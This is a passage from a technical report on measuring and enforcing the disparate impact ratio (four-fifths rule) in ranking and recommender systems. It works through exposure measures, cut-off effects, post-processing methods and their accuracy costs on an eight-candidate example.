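The weight is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.43 for fourth, falling to 0.32 by eighth. They take this formula from DCG, a common measure of ranking quality, and say that an operator could replace it with measured attention. They write the logarithm without a base, but the base cancels in any ratio. If a system varies its lists, an item's exposure is its average weight over those lists, so two similar candidates could take turns at the top.

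Sorting by relevance can turn a very small difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure. In an example from the same paper, three men have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so the men take the top three positions. The groups' average relevance differs by 0.03, but their average exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, which fits the difference between the averages. The ratio of the averages is 0.55. They also note that biased employers could have caused the men's small advantage in relevance, a problem their method does not address.

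They define three conditions that a ranking could meet:

- Equal average exposure: the average weight is the same in both groups, regardless of relevance.
- Exposure proportional to relevance: average exposure divided by average relevance is the same in both groups.
- Expected clicks proportional to relevance: a user clicks on an item after looking at it and finding it relevant, so an item's expected clicks are its exposure times its relevance. The group average of this product, divided by the group's average relevance, is the same in both groups.

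Singh and Joachims's "disparate impact ratio" compares groups' expected clicks relative to relevance, unlike the employment ratio, which uses neither clicks nor relevance. Demographic parity, which they define as equal average exposure, is the closest of their conditions to the employment ratio. Their "disparate treatment" condition requires exposure proportional to relevance, and a system could commit disparate treatment in the legal sense by using group membership to meet it.

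In the eight-candidate list, candidates from group A are in places 1, 2, 4 and 5, and those from group B are in places 3, 6, 7 and 8. The table compares the groups on each measure. Relevance is 1 for candidates labelled relevant and 0 for the others.

| Measure | A | B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the top four | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Average score | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Average exposure | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
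| Average exposure / average relevance | 0.82 | 1.51 | 1.84 |
| Expected clicks / average relevance | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

B is behind on every measure except exposure relative to relevance, where it is well ahead. Its average relevance is a third of A's but its average exposure is 61% of A's, so making exposure proportional to relevance would mean moving B candidates down. The comparison of clicks favors A. With yes-or-no labels, it reduces to the average exposure of the relevant candidates, which is 0.69 for the three in A and 0.50 for B1, the only one in B, so B's figure depends entirely on B1's position. Any bias in the labels also affects both the click comparison and exposure relative to relevance, but not average exposure.

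The exposure ratio of 0.61 applies only if the recruiter reads all eight names. If the recruiter stops after four, places 5 to 8 should have a weight of zero, as in the version of DCG that counts only the first k places. The exposure ratio is then 0.24, which is lower than the selection ratio because B's only candidate in the top four is in third place.

The exposure ratio over a full list also has a rather high minimum. If all four B candidates came last, the selection ratio for the top four would be 0, but the exposure ratio would still be 0.54. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore much easier to approach on exposure than on selections.

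### A different cut-off

The selection ratio can change a lot with the length of the list. For lists of one to eight places, the example gives ratios of 0, 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. The ratio reaches one at eight places because everyone is on the list. Before that it goes up and down, so a recruiter who asks for five names instead of three gets a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.50 from the same model and scores.

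This problem has already affected regulation. New York City's first draft of its audit rules compared the groups' average scores, which for two groups is the score p-rule. The city then switched to the median-based ratio it uses now. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither is reliable, because each reduces two distributions to one comparison. In one of their examples, both groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50 but different standard deviations, and both measures give a ratio of one. With standard deviations of 2 and 18, a cut-off at 55 would select 0.6% of the first group and 39% of the second, a ratio of 0.02. A cut-off at 45 would favour the first group instead, selecting 99% of it and 61% of the second.

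Those distributions are extreme, but Filippi and colleagues also found disagreements in real hiring data. A recruitment company gave them scores from ten models for 77,460 candidates. The company selected everyone who scored above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. They checked each model for gender and ethnicity, which gave 20 cases. In four of these, the ratios at the company's cut-off and at the median fell on opposite sides of 0.8. In three of those four, the ratio failed at the company's cut-off and passed at the median.

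Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off and reporting either the average or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the eight candidates, the average over the eight list lengths is 0.42, and only the list with everyone on it reaches 0.8. These summaries are helpful when the list length is unknown. An operator who knows that recruiters always look at four names would do better to use the ratio at four. Filippi and colleagues allow for this by letting the auditor give more weight to the likely cut-offs.

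### More than two groups

With several groups, the analyst has to choose a denominator for the ratio. The federal Guidelines use the rate of the group with the highest rate. Feldman and colleagues choose one group as the default and compare each of the others with it. Zafar and colleagues compare people who have a given attribute value with everyone else.

The choice of reference group can change whether a tool passes. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets out the audit rules of New York City's consumer and worker protection department, includes a made-up audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants are the largest category and have the lowest share scoring above the median, 37.5%, while Hispanic applicants have the highest, 64.2%. If white applicants are the reference group, every other category has a ratio above one and the tool passes.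 Under the city's rule, which divides by the highest share, four of the seven categories fall below 0.8, including white applicants at 0.58.

Finer categories tend to produce lower ratios. In another of DCWP's examples, women's selection rate is 0.979 times men's, and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic category is 0.84. When the auditor combines sex with race and ethnicity, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women. But only 17 Native American women applied, and the tool selected seven. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

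The city allows an auditor to leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Native American women are 0.7% of applicants in this example, so the auditor could drop the only ratio below 0.8. The auditor would have to justify the exclusion and still publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate. This is a reasonable compromise for an audit, but the smallest groups could get the least protection from a rule based on ratios.

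### Small samples

In an example from *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), an employer selects the CVs of four out of ten men and three out of ten women. The ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

With numbers this small, a fair system will usually fail the four-fifths rule. If a system gives each of ten men and ten women an independent 40% chance of selection, the p-rule will be below 0.8 about 66% of the time. With 100 people in each group, this happens about 20% of the time, and with 1,000 in each it almost never does.

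An operator who enforced a minimum ratio of 0.8 on every short list drawn from ten men and ten women could therefore alter two lists in three, even if the system had treated the sexes identically. Calculating the ratio over many searches would avoid most of these false alarms. But a ratio near one over all searches could hide some kinds of job in which women rarely make the list and others in which men rarely do.

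## How a trained recommender's outputs are changed to meet the ratio

The methods below start from a trained model's scores or lists and a record of who belongs to which group. In the eight-candidate example, most of them choose the same top four. Any method that gives each group two places and fills them with that group's highest-scored members must choose A1, A2, B1 and B2. The methods differ in how they order those four and in how their results change when the required ratio is 0.8 instead of one.

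### Group rescaling

Rescaling needs scores that are never negative and a group label for each item. Krasanakis and colleagues use it as a simple baseline in their work on ranking the nodes of a graph. Let r[v] be the score of item v and φ the protected group's share of all the items. The new score is

φ × r[v] / (sum of the protected group's scores) if v is in the protected group, and

(1 − φ) × r[v] / (sum of the other group's scores) if it is not.

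The second denominator in the printed formula has an extra factor, evidently a mistake, that would make it zero. The new scores add up to 1, and each group's share of that total equals its share of the items, so the score p-rule is 1.

In the example, φ is 1/2. Multiplying the results by 4.20 restores the original total without changing the order or the ratio. Together, the steps multiply A's scores by 0.75 and B's by 1.5.

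| New place | Candidate | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 2 | A1 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| 3 | B2 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | A3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 6 | A4 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 7 | B3 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 8 | B4 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Each group now has two of the first four places, so the selection ratio is one. If a recruiter looks at only the first three names, B1, A1 and B2, B's selection rate is twice A's, so the p-rule is 0.5. The original list also had a p-rule of 0.5 at three places, but in A's favour.

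Equalizing the average scores can also leave the selection ratio unchanged. Suppose B1 had a score of 1.40 and the other three B candidates had zero. B's average would still be 0.35, and multiplying B's scores by 1.5 would still bring the score p-rule to 1. But the other three would stay at zero, so the top four would be B1, A1, A2 and A3, with a selection ratio of 0.33.

B1's new score of 1.05 is a problem if the scores are probabilities, such as the chance that a candidate replies to a message. Dividing every score by 1.05 would bring them back into range, but A1's chance of replying would then appear to be 0.64 instead of 0.90. This wouldn't affect a system that only sorts the scores, but it could cause errors in one that combines them with other estimates.

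The result also depends on where zero falls on the model's score scale. Adding 5 to all eight scores before rescaling would leave the original order unchanged, but the rescaled order would become B1, A1, A2, B2, A3, B3, A4, B4. A recruiter with three places would then see two candidates from A instead of one. This makes rescaling poorly suited to models trained with Bayesian Personalized Ranking.

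For a score p-rule of 0.8, B needs only 44% of the total score, so the operator multiplies B's scores by 1.33 and A's by 0.83. The new top four, in order, are B1, A1, A2 and B2. This is again two candidates from each group, so a target of 0.8 for the scores produces a selection ratio of one.

Rescaling multiplies every score in a group by the same number, so it preserves the order within each group. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos warn that methods that adjust each score separately can lose this order. If the goal is only to raise a group's total score, adding a little to its lowest-scoring members helps as much as adding the same amount to its highest-scoring members.

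The guarantee covers only the pool for which the operator calculated the multipliers. Krasanakis and colleagues describe a hypothetical method that reaches a p-rule of 100% over a whole graph but only 1% over the nodes someone wants to evaluate.

### Separate thresholds for the groups

Some systems accept everyone above a cut-off instead of filling a fixed number of places. The operator of such a system can raise the ratio by giving each group its own cut-off. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that this is the most accurate way to meet a given p-rule, provided that the scores are correct probabilities. However many people the system accepts from a group, it will be right most often if it accepts those with the highest probabilities, so the operator only has to choose how many to accept from each group.

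Their algorithm answers that question one person at a time. It starts from a common cut-off of 0.5 and considers two kinds of change: accepting someone from B or rejecting someone from A. For a target of 0.8, it measures the remaining shortfall as

0.8 × (A's selection rate) − (B's selection rate).

It then ranks the changes by how much each would reduce the shortfall per unit of expected accuracy loss, and makes them in order, starting with the highest, until the shortfall is gone.

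If the eight scores are probabilities, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts the same four as before, A1, A2, B1 and A3, but not A4, which is exactly at the cut-off. The shortfall is 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.35. Accepting B2 would reduce it by 0.25. B2 has a 42% chance of being suitable, so the expected number of correct decisions would fall by 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. The reduction in the shortfall per expected correct decision lost is therefore 0.25/0.16 = 1.56. Rejecting A3 would reduce both the shortfall and the expected number of correct decisions by 0.20, which gives 1.00. Every other change gives less than 0.4.

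The algorithm therefore accepts B2 first, which raises the ratio to 0.67 and temporarily gives the recruiter five names. It then rejects A3 and stops at a ratio of 1. It cannot stop at 0.8 with only four people in each group, though in a large pool it could stop very close to any target.

A ratio does not limit how many people a system selects, so separate cut-offs for each group can meet it by selecting many more people overall. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives examples of this from models that predict whether borrowers will default, where selection is bad for the person selected. Adjusting the cut-offs brought the ratios in two lending data sets to 0.973 and 0.992. With one type of model, the predicted default rate rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income quartile, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. A recommender with a fixed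 number of places cannot fail in this way, because each additional place for one group has to come from the other.

### Quotas in the top k

When the number of places is fixed, a quota is the natural counterpart of a separate cut-off. A quota for the whole list may not be enough, because users stop reading at different points. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA*IR*, describe a search for economists on the job platform XING in which men made up 73% of the first 40 results but 90% of the first ten.

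Geyik and colleagues therefore set limits at every place. If p is the desired share for a group, the first k places must contain at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. The simplest of their algorithms, which LinkedIn deployed, takes each group's candidates in order of score and fills the list from the top:

1. If any group is about to fall below its minimum, take the best remaining candidate from such a group.
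2. Otherwise, take the best remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.
3. Move to the next place and repeat.

In the example, a desired share of one half for each group gives the order A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3, A4, B4. A1 goes first because it has the highest score. B1 is next because group B must have at least one member in the first two places. A2 takes third place because it scores higher than B2, and B2 takes fourth because group B must have at least two members in the first four places. The selection ratio is one at every even list length.

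For a ratio of 0.8, B needs 44% of the places and A 56%. In a list of four, 44% is 1.78 places, which the algorithm rounds down to one. B1 already fills that place, so the algorithm returns the original top four, A1, A2, B1, A3, with a ratio of 0.33. An operator who wants every list to pass the four-fifths rule has to round the minimum up, which requires two B candidates in a list of four and 45 in a list of 100 from two equal groups. The ratio is then 1 in the shorter list and 45/55, or 0.82, in the longer one, so quotas can keep the ratio near 0.8 only if the list is long.

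With four or more groups, two of them can need another member at the same place in the ranking, and the algorithm can satisfy only one. Geyik and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with two or three groups. For more groups, they suggest looking ahead to see which will need a member soonest. Suppose the desired shares are 55%, 30% and 15%, and the first nine places hold five, three and one members of the three groups. No group needs another member at place ten. But the first group will need one by place 11 and the third not until place 14, so the cautious choice is someone from the first group. In simulations with up to ten groups, the look-ahead versions always met the minimums, though Geyik and colleagues could not prove that they always would. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes a version of this cautious rule in the open-source fairness toolkit AIF360.

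A fourth algorithm has a proof that covers any number of groups. It adds a candidate whenever a group's minimum rises, then moves that candidate up past lower-scored ones as long as this pushes no one below the lowest position their group's minimum allows.

Zehlike and colleagues use a more lenient quota, based on a statistical test. The test assumes that each place in a list goes to a protected candidate with probability p, and a list fails only if it has fewer protected candidates than this process would be likely to produce. With p at 50% and a 10% significance level, the list needs one protected candidate in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. With p at 30%, one in the first ten is enough, according to *FairSearch* (2019), which describes software containing their algorithm.

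The algorithm takes the best protected candidate when the test requires one and the best candidate overall when it does not. It would not change the eight-candidate list, since B1 is in the first four and B2 and B3 are in the first seven. Leaving the list unchanged is reasonable if the concern is that small lists often fail the four-fifths rule by chance, but a list that passes the test may still have a ratio below 0.8.

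Testing at every place gives a fair list many chances to fail. For a list of 100 with p at 50%, Zehlike and colleagues have to test each place at about the 2% level to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 10%. This correction makes the quota even more lenient.

All these quotas require enough candidates from each group. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, for example, tests six re-ranking methods that cut lists of 20, 50 or 100 items to ten. If a list of 20 contains only three B items, no method can meet a quota of five. Zehlike and colleagues guarantee that the quota will be met if each group has as many candidates as there are places. If a group has fewer, the top of the list will meet the quota but the bottom may not.

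Quotas can produce orders that rescaling cannot. Multiplying B's scores by a constant cannot give the order A1, B1, A2, B2, because the constant would have to be below 1.29 to keep B1 behind A1 and above 1.43 to put B2 ahead of A3. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that methods that only assign scores and sort by them do not reach the best trade-off between utility and fairness. Ten candidates can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so methods that choose an order directly can fill one place at a time to avoid searching through them all.

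### Repairing the score distributions

The disparate impact remover of Feldman and colleagues is meant to give every group the same distribution of scores. They designed it for a model's input data, such as test scores, and apply it to one numerical attribute at a time, but it works the same way on the model's output scores.

The method finds each person's percentile within their own group, looks up the score at that percentile in every group, and replaces the person's score with the median of those scores. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. In an invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 and men's average 400. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are at the same percentile of their groups, so both get 625.

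In the eight-candidate example, A1 and B1 are both first in their groups, so both get 0.80, the midpoint of 0.90 and 0.70. A2 and B2 get 0.61, A3 and B3 get 0.39, and A4 and B4 get 0.30. Every candidate is tied with one from the other group, so the ratio is one at every even list length. At odd lengths it is one on average if a coin toss settles the ties. This result is stronger than equal averages because it holds wherever the cut-off falls.

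For a partial repair, the operator chooses a number λ between 0 and 1:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × fully repaired score.

With λ = 0.5, the order is A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, A4, B3, B4. The top four do not change until λ reaches 0.45, when B2 passes A3 and the selection ratio jumps from 0.33 to 1. The score p-rule rises smoothly and reaches 0.8 at λ = 0.67. A given λ therefore does not correspond to a fixed ratio, and the operator has to try several values to find one that meets the target.

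This version, which Feldman and colleagues call geometric, keeps the order within each group. Their combinatorial version moves people between score values already present in the data, and it can put a weaker member of a group ahead of a stronger one. Zehlike and colleagues describe a variation for rankings that changes only the protected group's scores, so that they follow the other group's distribution. B1 would then get 0.90 and B2 0.80.

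The method works less well when one group is very small. Feldman and colleagues divide every group into as many bands as the smallest group has members and represent each band by its median. If B had three candidates and A had 300, each band in A would contain 100 people. A full repair would give everyone in a band the same score and lose the order among them.

A fully repaired score depends only on a person's percentile within their own group, so it closely resembles the scoring by racial percentile that Congress banned in 1991.

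### Optimising over random rankings

Singh and Joachims let the system show different rankings to different users, which turns the search for the best order into a much easier problem. Their method needs an estimate uᵢ of each item's relevance, a weight vⱼ for the attention that place j receives, and the groups. It chooses the probability Pᵢⱼ that item i appears in place j so as to maximise

the sum over all i and j of uᵢ × Pᵢⱼ × vⱼ.

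The probabilities must add up to 1 for each item across the places and for each place across the items. Another constraint makes the two groups' average exposure equal. The objective and all the constraints are sums of the unknown probabilities multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

The solution is a table of probabilities, but users need a list. The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition turns any such table into a weighted mix of ordinary rankings. The mix needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings for N items, which is 50 for eight candidates. The system then picks one of these rankings at random according to the weights. To avoid confusing people, Singh and Joachims suggest linking the choice to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search gets the same list.

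For the eight candidates, with the scores as relevance and the logarithmic weights from the exposure calculation above, the solution uses only two rankings. In 72% of cases the system shows B1, A1, A2, B2, A3, A4, B3, B4. In the other 28%, A1 and B1 swap places. Adding 0.20 to each of B's scores and sorting gives the same rankings, with B1 and A1 tied at 0.90. The program breaks this tie at the rate that makes exposure equal. Adding 5 to all eight scores beforehand would change the result of rescaling but not the program's answer.

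B's average exposure divided by A's is 1.11 when B1 is first and 0.76 when A1 is first, so the two groups get equal exposure only on average over many lists. The guarantee of equal exposure therefore means little if the system serves one recruiter who searches once.

An operator can replace the equality with a requirement that B's average exposure be at least 0.8 times A's, which is still linear. B1 then needs to be first in only 13% of cases. An operator who cares about places on a short list instead of exposure can give the first k places a weight of 1 in the constraint and the others a weight of 0. A single list of odd length can't treat two groups of four equally, but a system can do so on average. With three places, for example, it can show one B candidate half the time and two the other half.

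The program assumes that the relevance estimates are correct, although in practice they come from a model. The equal-exposure constraint also ignores relevance, which can make the rankings much less useful. In their example of three men and three women, Singh and Joachims point out that if the women's relevance fell to between 0.01 and 0.03, the program would still produce the same rankings, and roughly every second result would be of little use.

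### Editing users' lists

FaiRecSys, by Edizel and colleagues, protects the users who receive recommendations. It takes a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, with a 1 wherever the system recommends the item to the user. It also takes each user's value for a binary protected attribute, such as sex. It is designed to make that attribute hard to guess from a user's recommendations while changing them as little as possible.

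The measure is the average of the error rates for men and women when someone guesses users' sex from their lists as well as possible. Zero means the lists reveal everyone's sex, and 0.5 means they reveal nothing about it. The best guess for a given list is the sex with the larger share of members who receive it. FaiRecSys raises the error by giving some users a list that currently suggests the other sex.

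Suppose four men and four women all have different lists. Anyone who knows which list belongs to whom can guess a person's gender perfectly from their list. If one woman's list is replaced with a man's, a guesser who assumes that the shared list belongs to a man is wrong about one woman in four, and the average error rises from 0 to 1/8. Once each woman has a different man's list, the error reaches 1/2. This satisfies the criterion perfectly, but no woman gets the recommendations the system made for her.

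The algorithm first moves users from the smaller group, because each of them raises the average error by more. It can minimise either the number of users whose lists change or the number of individual recommendations that change. To minimise the number of recommendations changed, it matches users to similar lists by solving a standard network problem. It makes only changes that leave the best guess for each list unchanged, which limits how much it can raise the error. For a data set of film ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women, the highest error it can reach is 0.39.

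FaiRecSys does not control the disparate impact ratio. If the average error in guessing a user's gender from the recommendations is at least 0.39, the rates at which any item is recommended to men and women can differ by at most 0.22, because a larger gap would allow a better guess from that item alone. But an item could still be recommended to 5% of men and no women, which gives a ratio of zero.

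### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods on the properties that an operator would need to check before using one to enforce the four-fifths rule.

| Method | Order within a group | What the guarantee covers | Can it stop at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group rescaling | Kept | Average scores in the pool | Yes, for the score p-rule |
| Separate thresholds | Kept | Selections in the pool used to set them | Yes, in a large pool |
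| Quotas | Kept | Each list, if there are enough candidates | Only on long lists, rounding up |
| Distribution repair | Kept by the geometric version | Score distributions in the pool | By trying values of λ |
| Ranking linear program | Kept under equal exposure | The average over many lists | Yes |
| FaiRecSys | Replaces whole lists | All users together | No |

Quotas are the most direct choice for a recruiter's short list because they act on the selections that the four-fifths rule compares. The linear program seems better suited to a busy platform, where many users see the same items and an average over lists is meaningful. Rescaling is easiest to justify when other software uses the scores and there is no fixed list.

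All of the methods require information about group membership when the system produces its output. For example, according to the *Fairness* page of pygrank's documentation, programmers using this graph-ranking library should supply the information whenever they call a fairness-aware method. Some developers try to avoid this requirement by using group membership only in training.

Lipton and colleagues show that a model trained to equalise hiring rates without seeing applicants' sex can favour an irrelevant trait associated with it. They invented hiring data in which past decisions depended only on experience, men had more experience and women had longer hair. They then trained a model with the method of Zafar and colleagues, which hides sex from the finished model. The model nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. As a result, some short-haired women with more than 12 years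 of experience lost their places, and some less experienced men with long hair gained places.

A test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme had a similar outcome. Lipton and colleagues added artificial bias by marking a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The model without access to applicants' sex changed 43 students from admitted to rejected, five of them women, and could not raise the p-rule above 77.6%. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with a drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point. For hiring in the United States, however, adjusting thresholds by group in this way carries the greater legal risk.

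## Why a ratio of one moves outputs away from the unconstrained model

If two groups have different average scores, equalising the averages requires changing some of the scores. The smallest possible change depends only on the gap between the averages and the sizes of the groups, so no algorithm can reduce it. On a short list, someone with a higher score has to lose a place to someone with a lower one.

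### The least that the scores can move

The derivation below is this report's own. Let w be group B's share of all the candidates, and let a and b be the average scores of A and B, with a greater than b. Suppose the total of all the scores has to stay the same, as it does under group rescaling. A score p-rule of 1 then requires both groups to have the overall average,

m = w × b + (1 − w) × a.

B's average has to rise by m − b = (1 − w)(a − b), and A's has to fall by a − m = w(a − b). Within a group, the average size of the changes cannot be smaller than the change in the group's average, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Weighting each group by its share gives a minimum average change of

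w × (1 − w)(a − b) + (1 − w) × w(a − b) = 2w(1 − w)(a − b).

In the eight-candidate example, w is 1/2 and the gap is 0.35, so the scores have to change by at least 0.175 on average. Group rescaling changes them by exactly this much. It lowers A's scores by a total of 0.70 and raises B's by the same amount, and 1.40 divided by eight is 0.175. Rescaling always attains the minimum because it only lowers A's scores and only raises B's, so changes within a group never cancel out.

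Other methods also attain this average change of 0.175 across the eight scores. The operator could subtract 0.175 from every score in A and add 0.175 to every score in B, or use the full distribution repair, which moves candidates of the same rank in A and B to the midpoint of their scores. The three methods differ if we measure the changes in other ways, such as dividing each change by the original score or squaring it.

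| Method | Average change | Average relative change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group rescaling | 0.175 | 0.375 | 0.038 |
| Adding a constant per group | 0.175 | 0.56 | 0.031 |
| Full distribution repair | 0.175 | 0.61 | 0.033 |

The closest published result seems to be a bound on prediction errors in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021). If predictions are statistically independent of group membership, the average absolute errors in the two groups add up to at least the gap between the groups' average true values. The same argument works for any predictions with equal group averages. If the original scores replace the true values, the average changes in A and B must add up to at least 0.35, and here they are 0.175 each.

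Zhao's bound does not require a fixed total. If the operator can change the total, the minimum average change is the gap multiplied by the smaller of w and 1 − w. This equals the fixed-total minimum when the groups are the same size. If B is a tenth of the pool, however, raising only B's scores changes scores by an average of 0.10 times the gap, compared with 0.18 times when the total is fixed.

A target of 0.8 requires less movement than a target of 1. In the example, the minimum is 0.117, two-thirds of the minimum for a score p-rule of 1. The original score p-rule is 0.50, so raising it to 0.8 covers about three-fifths of the gap to 1. The distance scores move is therefore roughly proportional to the increase in the score p-rule, though the loss on a short list usually follows a different pattern.

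Moving outputs away from the model's scores does not always reduce accuracy. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) shows that if the original model is the best possible predictor, the average squared distance between the new predictions and the original ones equals the increase in mean squared error. The paper also gives the smallest increase needed for every group to have the same distribution of predictions. The optimal method replaces each prediction with a weighted average of the predictions at the same percentile in every group. For two groups of equal size, this is the full repair in the table, so if the eight scores were the best possible predictions, 0.033 would be the smallest increase in mean squared error that makes the distributions identical. A recommender that underrates group B is not the best possible predictor, and moving its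 scores could make them more accurate.

### The relative change has no upper limit

A change of 0.1 matters more to a candidate with a score of 0.1 than to one with a score of 0.9, which is a reason to measure changes relative to the original scores. Let p be the original score p-rule, b/a. Group rescaling raises every score in B by a proportion of (1 − w)(1 − p)/p and lowers every score in A by a proportion of w(1 − p). The weighted average of the two is

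w(1 − w)(1 − p²)/p.

In the example, B's scores rise by 50% and A's fall by 25%, so the average size of the change is 37.5%. This agrees with the formula, which gives 0.25 × 0.75/0.5 = 0.375.

The relative change grows without limit as p approaches zero, because p is in the denominator. If B's scores are tiny compared with A's, the operator has to multiply them by a huge number. The absolute change is limited, because A can't lose more than the score it has. The table shows both changes for two groups of equal size.

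| Original score p-rule | Average change, as a share of the average score | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 2.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 25.00 |

Measurements by Krasanakis and Papadopoulos agree with the formula near the top of this table. They spread random starting values through five networks in eight ways and then rescaled the scores. In three of the eight cases, the average original p-rule was 0.934 and rescaling caused an average relative change of 0.032. The formula also gives 0.032 when w(1 − w) is set to 0.231, its average over the five networks. In the other five cases, the formula comes within about 5% of the measured change. But the original p-rules were all around 0.9, so these tests provide little evidence about the steep part of the curve.

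An average can also hide how unevenly a change affects the groups. If B is a tenth of the pool and p is 0.5, the average relative change is 13.5%, even though B's scores rise by 90% and A's fall by 5%.

Group rescaling does not give the smallest possible relative change. The operator could get a smaller one by changing only the highest scores, because the same absolute change is a smaller fraction of a high score. Raising B1 from 0.70 to 1.40 and lowering A1 from 0.90 to 0.20 would make the group averages equal, with an average relative change of 0.22 instead of 0.375. But A1, the best candidate, would drop to sixth place, the top four would become B1, A2, A3 and A4, and the selection ratio would still be 0.33. A small relative change is therefore weak evidence that a method has preserved what was useful in the original scores.

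### Which comparisons change

Rescaling keeps the order within each group but can change the order between groups. Setting the score p-rule to 1 multiplies B's scores by 1/p relative to A's, so a candidate from B overtakes any candidate from A whose original score was higher by a factor of less than 1/p.

This factor is 2 in the example. The A candidate was originally ahead in 14 of the 16 pairs with one candidate from each group. Rescaling reverses five of these: B1 passes A1 and A2, and B2 passes A2, A3 and A4. A1 stays ahead of B2 because 0.90 is more than twice 0.42. If the original score p-rule had been 0.9, rescaling would have reversed only pairs whose scores differed by less than about 11%.

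Some reversals matter more to the recruiter than others. B1, A1 and A2 are all relevant, so their order makes little difference if the recruiter reads the whole short list. The order of B2 and A4 also matters little, because both are irrelevant. The harmful reversals put B2 ahead of A2 and A3, and only the one with A3 changes who gets into the top four. The average change of 0.175 does not show these differences, because it treats a change that crosses the cut-off like any other.

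### The price of each place

The unconstrained top four have scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, which add up to 3.00. If the scores are correct probabilities, the recruiter can expect three relevant candidates. Replacing A3 with B2, the swap that reduces the total least, lowers it to 2.82, a loss of 0.18, or 6%.

Replacing A2 with B3 as well would reduce utility by another 0.62, more than three times the loss from the first swap. An operator who wanted a ratio of one would not make this second swap, since it would give B three places and A one. But in a larger pool, reaching a ratio of one takes many swaps, and the operator first uses up those that lose little utility.

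Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 candidates, with predicted relevance scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in A and between 0 and 0.8 in B. Selecting the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates sets the cut-off at 0.50 and takes 625 from A and 375 from B, a ratio of 0.60. To raise the ratio, the operator replaces the lowest-scoring selected candidates from A with the highest-scoring unselected candidates from B. The first swap involves two candidates who score about 0.50, so it barely changes the total predicted relevance. Reaching a ratio of 0.8 takes 70 swaps and lowers the total by 3.9, from 712.5. Going from 0.8 to 1 takes only 55 more swaps but lowers the total by another 8.6, because the gap between the swapped candidates' scores keeps growing. By the end, the operator is replacing A candidates who score 0.60 with B candidates who score 0.40.

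The whole correction reduces predicted relevance by 1.8%, so the loss can be small even when it is rising. Because it rises, an operator who stops at a ratio of 0.8 probably avoids the swaps that lose the most relevance.

The cost does not always rise faster than the ratio. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) prove that each further step towards fairness costs at least as much as the last for a family of measures that includes the difference in selection rates, but they warn that the proof does not cover the disparate impact ratio. Each swap raises that ratio by more as it approaches one. If two groups of equal size share 100 places, going from 30 to 31 places for group B raises the ratio by 0.02, while going from 49 to 50 raises it by 0.04. If every swap cost the same, the cost per unit of ratio would therefore fall as the ratio approached one. The usual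 pattern holds only if the cost per swap rises quickly enough to offset this effect. On very short lists there may be no pattern at all, since a single swap in the eight-candidate example takes the ratio from 0.33 to 1.

### Why each group gets its own threshold

The best way to choose the swaps leads to a separate threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove this for algorithms that help judges to decide whom to detain before trial. They measure the utility of a decision rule by adding up, over everyone it detains,

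(the probability that the person would commit a violent crime if released) − c,

where c is the cost of detaining someone, in units of crimes prevented. Without a fairness constraint, it is best to detain everyone whose probability is above c, regardless of race. A constraint that requires equal detention rates fixes the same proportion for every group. The best rule then takes the highest-probability members of each group until it reaches that proportion. The lowest probability it accepts will generally differ between groups, so the single threshold becomes several.

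The argument applies to a recommender if we replace the probability of a crime with the probability that a candidate is relevant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that it holds when the number of selections is fixed, as on a short list. In the eight-candidate example, the single threshold can be between 0.50 and 0.60. Equal selection rates require a threshold between 0.60 and 0.80 for A and between 0.18 and 0.42 for B.

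Lipton and colleagues use the same reasoning in their proof for the p-rule. They add that thresholds remain optimal if the operator promises that nobody from the disadvantaged group will lose a selection because of the constraint.

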